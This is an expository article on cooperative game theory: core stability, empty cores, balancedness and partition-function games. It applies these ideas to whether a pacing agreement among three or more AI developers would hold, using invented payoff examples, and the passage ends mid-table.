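# Core stability and penalty clauses in multi-party externality games among AI developers

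## Background: externalities, joint agreements and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what people or firms can gain by acting together and how they can divide the gain. One of its central ideas is the core, the set of divisions that give no group inside an agreement a reason to leave and make its own deal. In some situations no such division exists, and the core is empty. Economists have argued since 1981 about what an empty core means for the Coase theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if bargaining costs nothing, people who harm one another will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, one that leaves the largest possible total to share.

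The argument now applies to artificial intelligence. The leading developers have called for shared limits on their own work, which suggests that each expects to gain from a joint safety agreement. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that such an agreement would hold. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for shared limits again on 30 November. By then, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, eleven weeks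 had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies in the accord set deadlines for an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and for a review by a board committee by the end of January 2027. These milestones concern each company's own controls and do not set a common pace.

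The usual explanation for developers' reluctance to slow down is competition. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any laboratory could in theory slow down whenever it liked, and Anthropic did delay the training of its next model by six weeks. But a developer that paces (holds its work to a safer speed) loses ground to rivals that race (develop as fast as they can). A joint agreement removes this disadvantage because the rivals slow down too. With three or more signatories, however, two of them may be able to do better under a deal of their own than under the full agreement, a danger that has received much less attention. If every possible division of the gains leaves some pair in that position, the agreement will not be stable, even if the signatories have good intentions and the total gain is large.

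### A two-party externality

An externality is an effect of one party's action on another party's payoff for which the first party neither pays nor receives anything. Smoke from a factory is the standard example. A developer also imposes an externality when its speed pushes its rivals to cut their safety testing.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) used the example of a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land. The cattle stray and trample the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons, and three destroy 6, so the third steer alone costs the farmer $3. A fence would cost $9 a year, more than the damage it would prevent. Coase did not specify the profit from the cattle, so suppose that the first steer earns the raiser $5, the second $4 and the third $2, that a fourth would earn nothing, and that the farmer would make $20 if there were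 no cattle.

| Steers | Raiser's profit | Crop damage | Farmer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| 1 | $5 | $1 | $19 | $24 |
| 2 | $9 | $3 | $17 | $26 |
| 3 | $11 | $6 | $14 | $25 |

If the raiser owes nothing for the damage, he keeps three steers, since the third still earns him $2. The two neighbours together would be $1 better off with a herd of two. The farmer can persuade the raiser to give up the third steer with a side payment, money that passes between parties to make an agreement acceptable to each. Giving it up costs the raiser $2 and saves the farmer $3, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. They will not cut the herd to one, because the second steer is worth $4 to the raiser and destroys only $2 of crops.

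Now suppose that the law makes the raiser pay for the crops. One steer leaves him $4 after compensation, two leave him $6, and three leave him $5. He keeps two without any bargaining. In both cases the third steer costs him $3, either as compensation he must pay or as a payment he could have had from the farmer and did not get. Coase drew a further lesson from examples like this one: the harm is reciprocal. To spare the farmer is to hurt the raiser, and the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. (He never used the word "externality", which he thought implied a need for the state to act.)

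### The Coase theorem

The economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem later, in a 1966 textbook. Dozens of versions have appeared since, many inconsistent with one another. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) sorts them by separating two claims.

The efficiency claim is that, if transaction costs (the costs of negotiating, concluding and enforcing agreements) are zero, rational parties will reach an efficient allocation of resources, whoever held the legal rights at the start. The stronger invariance claim is that they will reach the *same* allocation whoever held the rights. The cattle example satisfies both, because the herd ends up at two under either rule. The liability rule does affect who gets the money: the farmer ends with between $14 and $15 without liability and $20 with it.

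Invariance needs extra conditions for this reason. In Medema's statement of the theorem, preferences must be such that, roughly, moving money between parties does not change which allocation is efficient, and everyone must have enough money to pay what an outcome is worth to them. A farmer who cannot raise $2 will not buy out the third steer, however much he minds it. The efficiency claim does not depend on these two conditions. It matters most for a safety agreement, and if it fails, invariance fails too.

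Critics, however, found a gap in the efficiency claim. Coase's defenders tended to assume that parties who see a gain will find a way to take it, without explaining how. Medema reports one critic's complaint that, for two parties, this makes the theorem "a mere hypothesis on the solution concept", because efficiency follows directly from the assumption that bargainers leave no gain untaken. A more demanding test is whether the core is non-empty, meaning that there is an efficient agreement that no party or group of parties could improve on by leaving.

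Coase might not have cared much for the exercise. The bargaining result took up 14 of his article's 44 pages, and he meant it as a step towards studying a world with transaction costs.

### Worth, superadditivity and the core

Game theory has two branches, which treat agreements differently. In non-cooperative theory, the actors are individual players who can reach only self-enforcing agreements, while in cooperative theory they are coalitions. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the standard definitions.

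Let N be the set of all parties, numbered 1 to n. A coalition S is any group of them that acts under a joint agreement, and a single party also counts as a coalition. The grand coalition is N itself. The worth of a coalition, v(S), is the largest total payoff that its members can secure together. In the cattle example without liability, the raiser alone has a worth of 11, the farmer alone has 14, and the two together have 26.

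Most applications assume superadditivity. For any two coalitions S and T with no member in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

One assumption is that two groups that join forces can do at least as well as they did apart, if only because they could sign one agreement and carry on as before. Ray cautions in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that this is reasonable in many settings but not all.

A division gives each party i a share xᵢ. It belongs to the core if it meets two conditions:

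- the shares add up to the worth of the grand coalition: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = v(N);
- every coalition S receives at least its own worth: the sum of xᵢ over the members of S is at least v(S).

The first condition makes the agreement efficient, since it hands out exactly the largest total. The second makes it stable. If a coalition S receives less than its worth v(S), its members can leave, earn v(S) by themselves, and split the difference so that each gains. Game theorists say such a coalition *blocks* the division. The idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881. Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

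### Why two parties always have a stable division

With two parties the conditions come to very little. The only coalitions smaller than the grand coalition are the parties themselves, so a division lies in the core if

x₁ + x₂ = v({1, 2}), x₁ ≥ v({1}) and x₂ ≥ v({2}).

The gain from cooperation is g = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), which superadditivity guarantees is not negative. If party 1 receives its own worth plus any fraction of g, and party 2 receives its own worth plus the rest, all three conditions hold. The core of a superadditive two-party game therefore contains at least one division, and it contains a range of them if g is positive. In the cattle example, g is $1, so the raiser's share can be anywhere from $11 to $12, which corresponds to a payment of $2 to $3 from the farmer.

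The same arithmetic applies to two AI developers, who may need a side payment to reach an agreement even when it would raise their total earnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that each would earn 10 if both raced, after allowing for the risk of a disaster, and that the first would earn 22 and the second 8 if both paced. Pacing raises the total from 20 to 30, but the second developer would refuse because it would lose 2. A payment of 2 to 12 from the first developer to the second would make both willing. Real safety rules can also impose uneven costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objected to Anthropic's proposals because they impose fixed costs that he thinks large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot.

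Two parties may still fail to settle, because the core contains many divisions and gives no way to choose among them. Coase left the exact payment to the parties' shrewdness as bargainers, and the economist Paul Samuelson replied in 1963 that two parties who can deal only with each other may haggle without reaching the optimum. The two-party result does establish that a suitable split exists and that, once the parties have agreed on it, neither can gain by leaving, since there is nobody else to leave with.

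With a third party, however, the core can be empty. Serrano's example is a majority vote among three players, in which any two can take a prize worth 1 and one player alone gets nothing. In any division of the prize, at least one player has a positive share, so the other two together have less than 1 and can gain by excluding that player and taking the whole prize. The core is therefore empty, although the game is superadditive. This is an extreme case because the third player adds nothing to the total, but the core can be empty even when full cooperation is strictly better than anything a pair can do. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed this in 1981 with an example of two polluting factories and a laundry, which opened the debate over the Coase theorem and the empty core.

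### What the definition assumes

The core tests a division of payoffs against every alternative that the parties could arrange, so the result is only as reliable as the description of those alternatives. Summarizing a coalition's prospects in one number, v(S), requires assuming that payoffs are transferable, meaning that money moves benefit between parties one for one. Developers can transfer cash or perhaps computing power to each other, but it is less clear that cash could compensate a company for losing its place at the frontier, or a founder for a risk that he thinks nobody should run. Where payoffs are not transferable, the theory replaces v(S) with the set of payoff combinations that each coalition can reach.

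The definition also takes each coalition's worth as given, and applying it assumes that the parties know these values. A pair of developers that overestimates what it could earn on its own may abandon a division that is in the core. If the pair instead underestimates that amount, it could stay in an agreement it would leave if it knew the correct figure.

The standard model also assumes that parties outside a coalition cannot stop it from obtaining its worth, and that those who leave ignore the people they leave behind, which Platt (2008) calls the core's "nonchalance". This fits poorly with externalities, where one group's payoff depends on what the others do. Even the farmer's worth of 14 holds only if the raiser does not keep a fourth steer out of spite, which would earn the raiser nothing and cost the farmer money. Ray considers the problem serious enough to make v(S) inadequate in many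 situations.

Finally, the parties must be free to leave and sign elsewhere. Serrano describes the core as suited to "unfettered coalitional interaction", in which any group may agree on something better and leave without owing the others anything. A voluntary accord among AI companies comes close to this description, but many commercial contracts do not. The three remedies that economists have proposed for an empty core all work by restricting the freedom to leave. A penalty clause makes a party that leaves or breaches the agreement pay a stated sum. Coase proposed this solution in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, his 1981 reply to Aivazian and Callen. A binding contract allows no change or exit without every signatory's consent. Limits on the bargaining, such as a rule that only certain groups may negotiate with each other, prevent a breakaway pair from making a deal.

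## A three-firm game with no stable efficient agreement, and the general condition

In Aivazian and Callen's example, smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C. The law does not make the factories pay for the damage, bargaining costs nothing, and any firm may make a deal with any other. The table gives the profits in thousands of dollars per period, as Coase restated them in his reply, where he did not dispute the arithmetic.

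| Firms acting together | Joint profit | Total if each acts alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| A and B | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| A and C | 31 | 27 | 4 |
| B and C | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The highest total, 40, requires both factories to shut down so that the laundry can work in clean air. Without a deal the three firms earn 35, so an agreement to close both factories creates 5 to share. C could pay A more than 3 and B more than 8 and still keep more than 24. If there were only one factory, an agreement like this would be stable.

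With two factories, each pair has an alternative of its own. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three firms. A division belongs to the core only if

a + b ≥ 15, a + c ≥ 31 and b + c ≥ 36.

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 82, and the three firms would need a total of at least 41. They have 40, so every division leaves some pair with less than it could earn alone, and the core is empty.

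Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, try a division of 5 for A, 10 for B and 25 for C. A and B receive the 15 they could earn together, but A and C receive 30 and could earn 31, which they could split as 5.5 and 25.5. Anything extra paid to C to stay in the agreement has to come from A or B, and those two would then have less than 15 and do better by combining. No division gives every pair as much as it could earn on its own, because the total of 40 is 1 too small.

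The same result follows from the limits on what each firm can keep. The three firms have 40 to divide. B and C can earn 36 without A, so they will not let A keep more than the remaining 4. By the same reasoning, B can keep at most 9 and C at most 25. These limits add up to 38, so any division of the 40 gives at least one firm more than its participation is worth to the other two, who would gain by dropping it.

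After subtracting what each firm earns alone, a single firm has 0, any pair has 4, and all three have 5. The subtraction doesn't change any firm's reasons to stay or leave, because it lowers the firm's share and the worth of every coalition containing that firm by the same amount. Satisfying all three pairs now requires a total of 6, but only 5 is available. All three firms are in the same bargaining position, even though the laundry earns eight times as much as factory A.

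### Where the numbers come from

The laundry earns 40 in clean air and 24 when both factories are running, so their combined smoke costs it 16. If A and C make a deal, C pays A to shut down while B keeps running. The pair's profit of 31 is then the laundry's profit under B's smoke alone, so B's smoke costs it 9. A deal between B and C leaves only A's smoke and a profit of 36, so A's smoke alone costs 4. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, gives these two damages the other way round, but only 4 for A and 9 for B fit the pair profits. A and B earn 15 together instead of 11. This gain is unrelated to smoke, and Robson interprets it as the result of economies of scale in production.

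Every pair thus gains 4, though in different ways:

- If A shuts down while B is running, A gives up 3 and the laundry's damage falls by 7, from 16 to 9.
- If B shuts down while A is running, B gives up 8 and the damage falls by 12, from 16 to 4.
- If A and B combine, their profits rise by 4 and the damage stays at 16.

Once any pair has made its deal, bringing in the third firm adds only 1 to the total gain. With A closed, for example, closing B costs 8 and saves 9. If the factories have already combined, closing them costs 15 and saves 16. The first deal achieves four-fifths of the total gain, so a pair gives up little by excluding the third firm.

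### Which numbers empty the core

Suppose A and B could earn less by combining, with the other figures unchanged. A and C still require 31 together, and B and C require 36, for a sum of 67. The core is non-empty if the three pair worths add up to at most 80, twice the total of 40, which means A and B must earn 13 or less together. At exactly 13, the only stable division gives 4 to A, 9 to B and 27 to C.

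Robson works through the case in which the factories earn 12 together. The core then contains a range of divisions, such as 4, 8 and 28. The merger still raises the factories' profits, but they give up less by agreeing to close, so C can afford to pay them both enough to stay in the agreement and keep enough to stay in it too.

A very large gain from combining would also make the core non-empty. If the merged factories earned more than 16, their profit would exceed the damage, and the efficient agreement would keep them open. The core would still be empty until their joint profit reached 19, because C could tempt either of them away. At 19 or more, A and B could divide their profit so that neither would accept an offer from C. The core is therefore empty when the joint profit is strictly between 13 and 19.

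Whether the core is empty also depends on how the smoke accumulates. The factories do damage of 4 and 9 separately, but 16 together. If the combined damage were only the sum, 13, C would earn 27 with both factories running. Closing both would then be efficient only if the factories earned no more than 13 together, and in that range the core is non-empty. If they earned more, combining and staying open would be efficient, and that agreement would also be stable. In this example, the core is empty only because the factories gain by combining and also do more damage together than the sum of their separate damages.

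### What happens if the polluters are liable

Now suppose that neither factory may run without the laundry's permission. A would pay up to 3 for a permission that costs C 4, and B would pay up to 8 for one that costs C 9. Together they could offer 15, but C would lose 16. C therefore refuses every offer, works in clean air and earns 40.

Any coalition that includes C is now worth 40, and any other coalition is worth 0. C must receive at least 40 to stay, which leaves nothing for A and B, so the core contains only the division (0, 0, 40). In the terms of *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025), this game is a multiple of a *unanimity game*, in which a coalition has a positive worth only if it includes every member of some fixed group, here just C. Such games always have a non-empty core, because the members of that group can share the whole worth and nobody can earn anything without all of them.

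A stable agreement therefore exists under one law but not the other, even though the smoke, profits and technology are the same. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the Coase theorem's efficiency and invariance claims both fail.

The mathematical economist Karl Vind thought this conclusion rested on a logical error. In *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind 1992), he read the efficiency claim as a statement about equilibria: if all parties can make any joint decision without cost, every equilibrium is optimal. An empty core means there are no equilibria, so the statement is true but has nothing to apply to. The theorem therefore holds, but the three firms still have no contract they would keep. Vind added that ensuring an equilibrium would generally require preventing individuals and pairs from doing what is best for them unless everyone affected benefits, and he considered such restrictions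 unrealistic and very hard to enforce by law.

Liability does not always ensure a non-empty core either. Gonzalez and Marciano (2017), in *De nouveaux éclairages sur le théorème de Coase*, studied one polluter with two victims. If the polluter needs the consent of both victims, the core is never empty. If it needs the consent of only one, it can make a deal with that victim at the other's expense, and in some cases the core is empty. Whether liability helps depends on what it lets each group obtain without the rest.

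### The condition for three parties

Adding up the pair conditions works for any three-party game. If the core is non-empty, then

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N).

This step proves only that the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient in a superadditive game, which we can show using a lower and an upper bound on each party's payoff. The lower bound is what the party can earn alone. The upper bound is v(N) minus what the other two can earn together, because they would reject any agreement that gave them less than that.

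Superadditivity ensures that each party's floor is at most its ceiling and that the floors sum to at most v(N). The pair condition is equivalent to the ceilings summing to at least v(N). One can therefore start with every party at its floor and raise the shares, keeping each at or below its ceiling, until they sum to exactly v(N). No party then gains by leaving alone. No pair gains by leaving either, because the third party takes at most its ceiling, which leaves the pair at least what it could earn by itself.

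In the simple form of the condition, the core is non-empty if the pairs' gains average two-thirds or less of the gain that all three firms could achieve together. In the example, each pair can achieve four-fifths of that gain, so no division is stable. Serrano's majority vote is the limiting case, where each pair can take everything and the average is one.

It also shows how far the example is from stability. If the full agreement produced 41 instead of 40, the only stable division would be 5, 10 and 26. A stable division would also exist if the full agreement still produced 40 but the pairs' worths fell by 2 in total. One pair could account for the whole fall, for example if A and B earned 13, or each of the three pairs could lose two-thirds of a unit.

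### More than three parties: balancedness

With four or more parties, groups of different sizes may want to leave, so comparing pairs is no longer enough to determine whether a stable efficient agreement exists. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition in the 1960s. Such an agreement exists if and only if the parties could not produce more by dividing their time among smaller coalitions than by all working together.

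A list of coalitions, which may overlap, is a *balanced collection* if each coalition T can be given a positive weight w(T) so that, for every party, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Zhao (2013), in *Two Mathematical Versions of the Coase Theorem*, interprets a weight as the fraction of the working day for which a coalition operates, so balance means that every party works exactly one full day. The three pairs of firms form a balanced collection with a weight of one half each, since every firm belongs to two pairs.

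A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection,

Σ w(T) · v(T) ≤ v(N).

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) expresses this condition as the requirement that no balanced collection is more efficient than the grand coalition. In the example, the three pairs, each weighted by one half, produce (15 + 31 + 36)/2 = 41, which is more than the grand coalition's 40, so the core is empty.

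One half of the theorem has a short proof. If a division is in the core, every coalition T receives at least v(T). We can multiply each of these inequalities by the coalition's weight and add them up. The weights on each party's share total 1, so the weighted shares add up to v(N), which must therefore be at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths.

The other half uses linear programming to find the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition smaller than the grand coalition. Zhao shows that this minimum equals the largest weighted sum that any balanced collection can produce, because the two problems are duals. If v(N) is at least this minimum, the parties can satisfy every coalition and give any surplus to anyone. For the three firms, the minimum is 41.

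*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) notes that only *minimal* balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection, need checking. Apart from the grand coalition, three parties have five: the three parties separately, each of the three ways to combine a pair with the remaining party, and the three pairs at half weight. Superadditivity guarantees the conditions for the first four, so only the pair condition needs checking.

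Four parties have more ways to destabilize an agreement. The four groups of three form a balanced collection with weights of one-third, so their worths may add up to at most 3v(N). Another collection contains the three pairs AB, AC and AD with weights of one-third, and the group BCD with a weight of two-thirds. It requires that

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(AD) + 2v(BCD) ≤ 3v(N).

Suppose, with invented figures, that all four parties can earn 10 together, that B, C and D can earn 8 without A, and that A can earn 5 with any one or two of the others. No other group earns anything. The left side is 5 + 5 + 5 + 16 = 31 and the right side is 30, so the core is empty. B, C and D will not let A keep more than 2. If A gets only 2, each of the others needs at least 3 to refuse a separate deal with A, so the four need at least 11 in total, but they have only 10. An agreement can therefore be unstable even if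 every smaller group would earn much less than the full group.

*On the closest balanced game* (2026) studies repairing an unstable game by changing the coalitions' worths as little as possible. In its simulations, the chance that the repaired game had exactly one stable division approached certainty as the number of parties grew. This already happens in the three-firm example. If the total stays at 40 and each pair's worth falls by two-thirds, the only stable division gives each firm one-third of the gain of 5. A remedy that is only just strong enough leaves the parties nothing to negotiate, and a small error in estimating the pair worths would make the agreement unstable again.

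Zhao proposes using the balanced collection itself as the solution. Each pair would operate for half a day, and the three firms would earn 41 and split it 5, 10 and 26. This is his answer to the economist Lester Telser, who wrote in 1994 that the Coase theorem "needs much repair" when the core is empty. But if the pairs can work in shifts, all three firms can agree to that schedule, so the grand coalition was worth at least 41 from the start. If they cannot, the core is still empty, and time-sharing only helps to interpret the weights. The profits also do not fit a schedule of shifts well. The 31 that A and C earn together assumes that B's smoke is reaching the laundry, but B would be idle during their shift.

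### Identical parties

The test becomes much simpler if the parties are interchangeable, so that a coalition's worth depends only on its size. Write f(s) for the worth of any group of s parties. With n parties in all, the core is non-empty if and only if

f(s)/s ≤ f(n)/n for every s smaller than n.

A stable division exists only if no smaller group has a higher worth per head than the full group. If this condition holds, an equal division is stable because it gives every group at least what it could earn alone. If it fails, some group objects to the equal division, and no unequal division is stable either. If an unequal division were stable, every reassignment of its shares among the parties would also be stable, and so would the average of them all, which is the equal division.

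In the simple form of the game, the three firms are interchangeable. A pair gets 2 per firm, while all three together get 5/3 per firm, so the core is empty. The three would need a total of 6 to match the pair's payoff per firm. With a fourth identical firm the total would have to be at least 8, and with a fifth at least 10.

The comparison is between averages, so an agreement can fail even if every additional member adds to the total. Suppose ten parties could earn 100 together and any seven of them could earn 77. Excluding three parties would waste up to 23, but the seven would still leave because they would earn 11 each instead of 10. An agreement is at risk if most of its gains are available without the last members to join.

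A stable agreement does exist in the opposite case, where an agreement achieves nothing until every party has signed. No smaller group can then earn anything by leaving, so any division of the gains is stable as long as no party receives less than it could earn alone. More generally, the core is non-empty in every *convex* game, where a party adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The three-firm game is far from convex, because a firm adds 4 when it joins one other and 1 when it joins two.

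### Does every added party threaten the agreement?

Two parties always have a stable division, but three may not. Dennis Mueller and Jean Magnan de Bornier both argued that the number of parties is not the only cause. Mueller pointed out that an empty core requires at least two externalities as well as more than two parties, as Guzzini and Palestrini report. According to Gonzalez and Marciano, Magnan de Bornier showed that the core in Aivazian and Callen's example is never empty if the two factories cannot merge.

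The simplest case is a newcomer who affects nobody and gains nothing from any deal, such as a second farmer in Coase's cattle example whose fields lie beyond the reach of the herd. Every coalition that includes him earns what it would earn without him, plus what he earns alone. If he receives what he earns alone, the others face the same bargaining problem as before, so if they had a stable division, they still have one. This holds for any number of parties.

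Magnan de Bornier's result covers a newcomer who affects one party but not the other, and superadditivity is enough to explain it. Suppose that A and B gain nothing by combining, so that v(AB) = v(A) + v(B). The full agreement must be worth at least as much as a deal between A and C with B on its own, and at least as much as a deal between B and C with A on its own:

v(N) ≥ v(AC) + v(B) and v(N) ≥ v(BC) + v(A).

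Adding these gives 2v(N) ≥ v(AC) + v(BC) + v(AB), which is the condition for a non-empty core. The same argument works for whichever pair has nothing to gain, so the core of a superadditive three-party game can be empty only if *every* pair can gain from a deal of its own. Adding a third party to a two-party game can therefore empty the core only if there are possible gains from a separate deal between the third party and each of the other two.

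With three parties, such gains are necessary for an empty core but not sufficient. In Robson's version, the factories still gain by combining, with a joint profit of 12, yet the core is non-empty. The absence of such gains protects less against an empty core as the number of parties grows. In the four-party example above, B and C gain nothing as a pair, but the core is still empty.

"Externality" is also a slightly loose word for what the newcomer must bring, because the precise requirement concerns what pairs can gain, whatever the source. Robson counts the factories' economies of scale as a positive externality, although a merger between two willing firms imposes no uncompensated effect on either. Gonzalez and Marciano provide a case in which the source is clearly an externality. They call a harm *transferable* if a polluter can move it from one victim to another, as when a cattle-raiser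 agrees with one farmer to graze the herd on another's field. They found that when the polluter is not liable and the parties expect the worst from outsiders, the core is never empty if the harm cannot be moved. If it can, the core may be empty, because one victim's deal with the polluter shifts the harm to the other.

### How often is the core empty?

Robson asked how likely such examples are. He put three-party games into the simple form and divided by the gain from full cooperation, so that all three parties together are worth 1 and each alone is worth 0. He then assumed that the worths of the three pairs were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The core is empty if they add up to more than 2. The possible combinations fill a unit cube, and those with an empty core form a pyramid that takes up one-sixth of it, in the corner where all three worths are close to 1. The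 core is therefore non-empty in five-sixths of cases, and Robson concluded that an empty core is "the exception rather than the rule".

The calculation is correct, but the result describes the cube and not any set of real disputes. A uniform draw from 0 to 1 assumes that the average pair can obtain half of the full gain. It makes a pair that gains almost nothing just as likely as one that gains almost everything. It also treats the pairs as unrelated, although the same technology and the same harm usually affect all of them. Other assumptions that are no less plausible on their face give very different answers:

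| Assumption about the pair gains, as fractions of the full gain | Chance of an empty core |
|---|---|
| One pair gains nothing | 0 |
| Independent, uniform from 0 to 1 (Robson) | 1/6 |
| Equal for all three pairs, uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Independent, uniform from 1/2 to 1 | 5/6 |
| Independent, uniform from 2/3 to 1 | 1 |

Raising the lower limit from zero to one half exactly reverses Robson's result. A variation closer to the original example fixes every profit except the joint profit of the two factories. If that profit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 11, where the factories gain nothing by combining, and 16, above which it would be efficient to keep them open, the core is empty in three-fifths of cases.

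Crettez (2019), in *The Coase Theorem, the Nonempty Core, and the Legal Neutrality Principle*, accepted the five-sixths figure but objected that it covers only half of the theorem. He calculated that the probability of the efficiency and invariance claims both holding can be as low as 3/8. In his appendix, he also draws the worths of two pairs under the other liability rule and gets 19/144, about 13%. These figures also rest on uniform draws, so they are no better than Robson's as estimates of how often bargaining fails.

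In a particular case, analysts can estimate the fraction of the full gain that each pair could secure without the third party. If those fractions average well below two-thirds, a stable division exists. If they average more than two-thirds, the parties will need something beyond a fair split to keep the agreement stable.

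## Three AI developers: how outsiders' reactions change what is stable

In the smoke example, the firm left out of a deal has no reason to change its behavior, so the other two know what they will earn. AI developers' earnings are harder to predict, because if two signatories leave a pacing agreement to race, their earnings depend on whether the third keeps pacing or races too.

A single number v(S) cannot reflect the third developer's choice. *N-person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) makes a coalition's worth depend on how everyone else is grouped. A *partition* places each party in exactly one group, and the *partition function* V(S; P) gives the worth of coalition S when the parties are grouped as in partition P. Three developers have five partitions: all together, all separate, and three with a pair and one outsider. A lone developer therefore has two possible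 worths, depending on whether its rivals have joined forces, while a pair has only one because a single outsider can be grouped in only one way.

Economists usually calculate these worths by assuming that each group maximizes its members' total payoff, given what the other groups are doing. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) uses this combination of bargaining within groups and competition between them to study research alliances and cartels.

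### What a departing group expects

A group that is thinking of leaving has to predict how the others will respond. Game theorists have proposed several assumptions, each of which produces its own version of the core:

- **Alpha-core:** the outsiders do whatever hurts the departing group most. The group leaves only if it would gain even then.
- **Gamma-core:** the outsiders split up and each acts in its own interest. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, applied this assumption to countries that pollute one another, and proved that a stable agreement with payments between countries always exists in their model.
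- **Delta-core:** the outsiders stay together as one group and act in that group's interest. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, study a generalization of this assumption and call the result the most myopic of the cores for such games.
- **Unchanged actions:** the outsiders keep doing exactly what the agreement required of them.

The last two assumptions are easy to confuse because outsiders "carry on as before" under both. Under the delta assumption, only the outsiders' alliances stay fixed, and their actions may change. For example, two developers could stay allied after a third leaves but decide to race.

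The alpha assumption makes agreements look very stable. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) object that it counts responses the outsiders would never rationally choose. A developer might be able to badly damage the other two by ruining itself, but they have little reason to stay in an agreement for fear of that. Their alternative assumption counts only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than they were before.

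### Racing and pacing with three developers

Suppose racing raises a developer's own payoff by 3 and lowers each of the other two developers' payoffs by 2. These figures are invented, and all payoffs are relative to the case where everyone paces.

| Number racing | Each racer gets | Each pacer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | – | −3 |

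Each developer that races gains 3 but reduces the others' combined payoff by 4, so the total payoff is largest when all three pace. Without an agreement, all three race, because racing earns each developer 3 more than pacing, whatever the others do. Each then ends up with −1.

Now suppose two of the three developers leave a pacing agreement together. When one of them races, it gains 3 and its partner loses 2, so the pair gains 1. Both therefore race, and the pair gains 2 in total. If the third developer responds by racing too, the pair loses 4 and ends up with −2. The two would have had 0 if they had stayed in the agreement and its value had been divided equally, so they won't leave if they expect this response.

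The alpha, gamma and delta assumptions all give this result, because racing is the outsider's most profitable response and also its most harmful. A developer that leaves on its own gets −1 under all three, since the other two would race whether or not they stayed together. Any division of the total of 0 that gives each developer at least −1 is in the core.

If outsiders keep pacing instead, the core is empty. A pair that leaves then gets 2, and a lone developer who leaves gets 3. Each pair must get at least 2 to stay, so the three developers need a total of at least 3, but only 0 is available. The cause differs from the one in the smoke example because here a single developer already gains by leaving. The three developers' expectations also cannot all be correct, since each expects to race while the other two pace. Assuming that outsiders keep pacing is reasonable only if they do not notice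 the departure or cannot speed up in time.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) models a departing group that is unsure how the outsiders will group themselves. The group assigns a probability to each possible grouping and compares its expected worth with its share of the agreement. The same method works for uncertainty about the outsiders' actions. If a pair believes that the third developer will keep pacing with probability q, it expects −2 + 4q and gains by leaving if q is greater than one half. A lone developer with the same belief about the other two expects −1 + 4q and gains by leaving if q is greater than one quarter. The variable q can also represent the fraction of the period that passes before the others respond.

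### When the remaining signatories would still pace

How the outsiders group themselves starts to matter if racing does more harm. Suppose a developer that races still gains 3, but each rival loses 4. If one developer left an agreement, the two that remained in it would now keep pacing, because if one of them raced, it would gain 3 and its partner would lose 4. The developer that left would then get 3. If the other two split up instead, all three would race and it would get −5.

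The gamma-core therefore includes the equal division, while the delta-core is empty because each developer would demand 3. A developer that is unsure what the others would do gains by leaving if it puts the chance that they stay together above five-eighths. Because the harm is severe, the remaining pair has a good reason to keep its restraint, and this restraint rewards the third developer for leaving.

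Cartels have a similar problem, since a firm that leaves can profit from the higher price the others maintain. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) analyses a cartel game in which the gamma-core is never empty. The delta-core is empty if there are very many firms, or if there are more than two and their costs are almost equal. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) finds that a group that leaves a cartel does worst when the firms outside the group act separately, which helps to explain why the gamma assumption favours stability in such markets.

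An externality in these games is positive if a merger between outsiders helps everyone else, and negative if it hurts them. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) shows that with positive externalities, every division in the delta-core is also in the gamma-core, so an agreement is easier to sustain if the remaining members are expected to split up. With negative externalities, the reverse is true.

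### A pair that pools its resources

This example returns to the original harm of 2 and adds another externality. Two developers who pool their resources and race gain a joint bonus of 3, half of it at the third developer's expense. The bonus is not available to developers who pace or to all three together.

| Grouping | No bonus | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three together, pacing | 0 in total | 0 in total |
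| A pair and one outsider, all racing | pair −2, outsider −1 | pair 1, outsider −2.5 |
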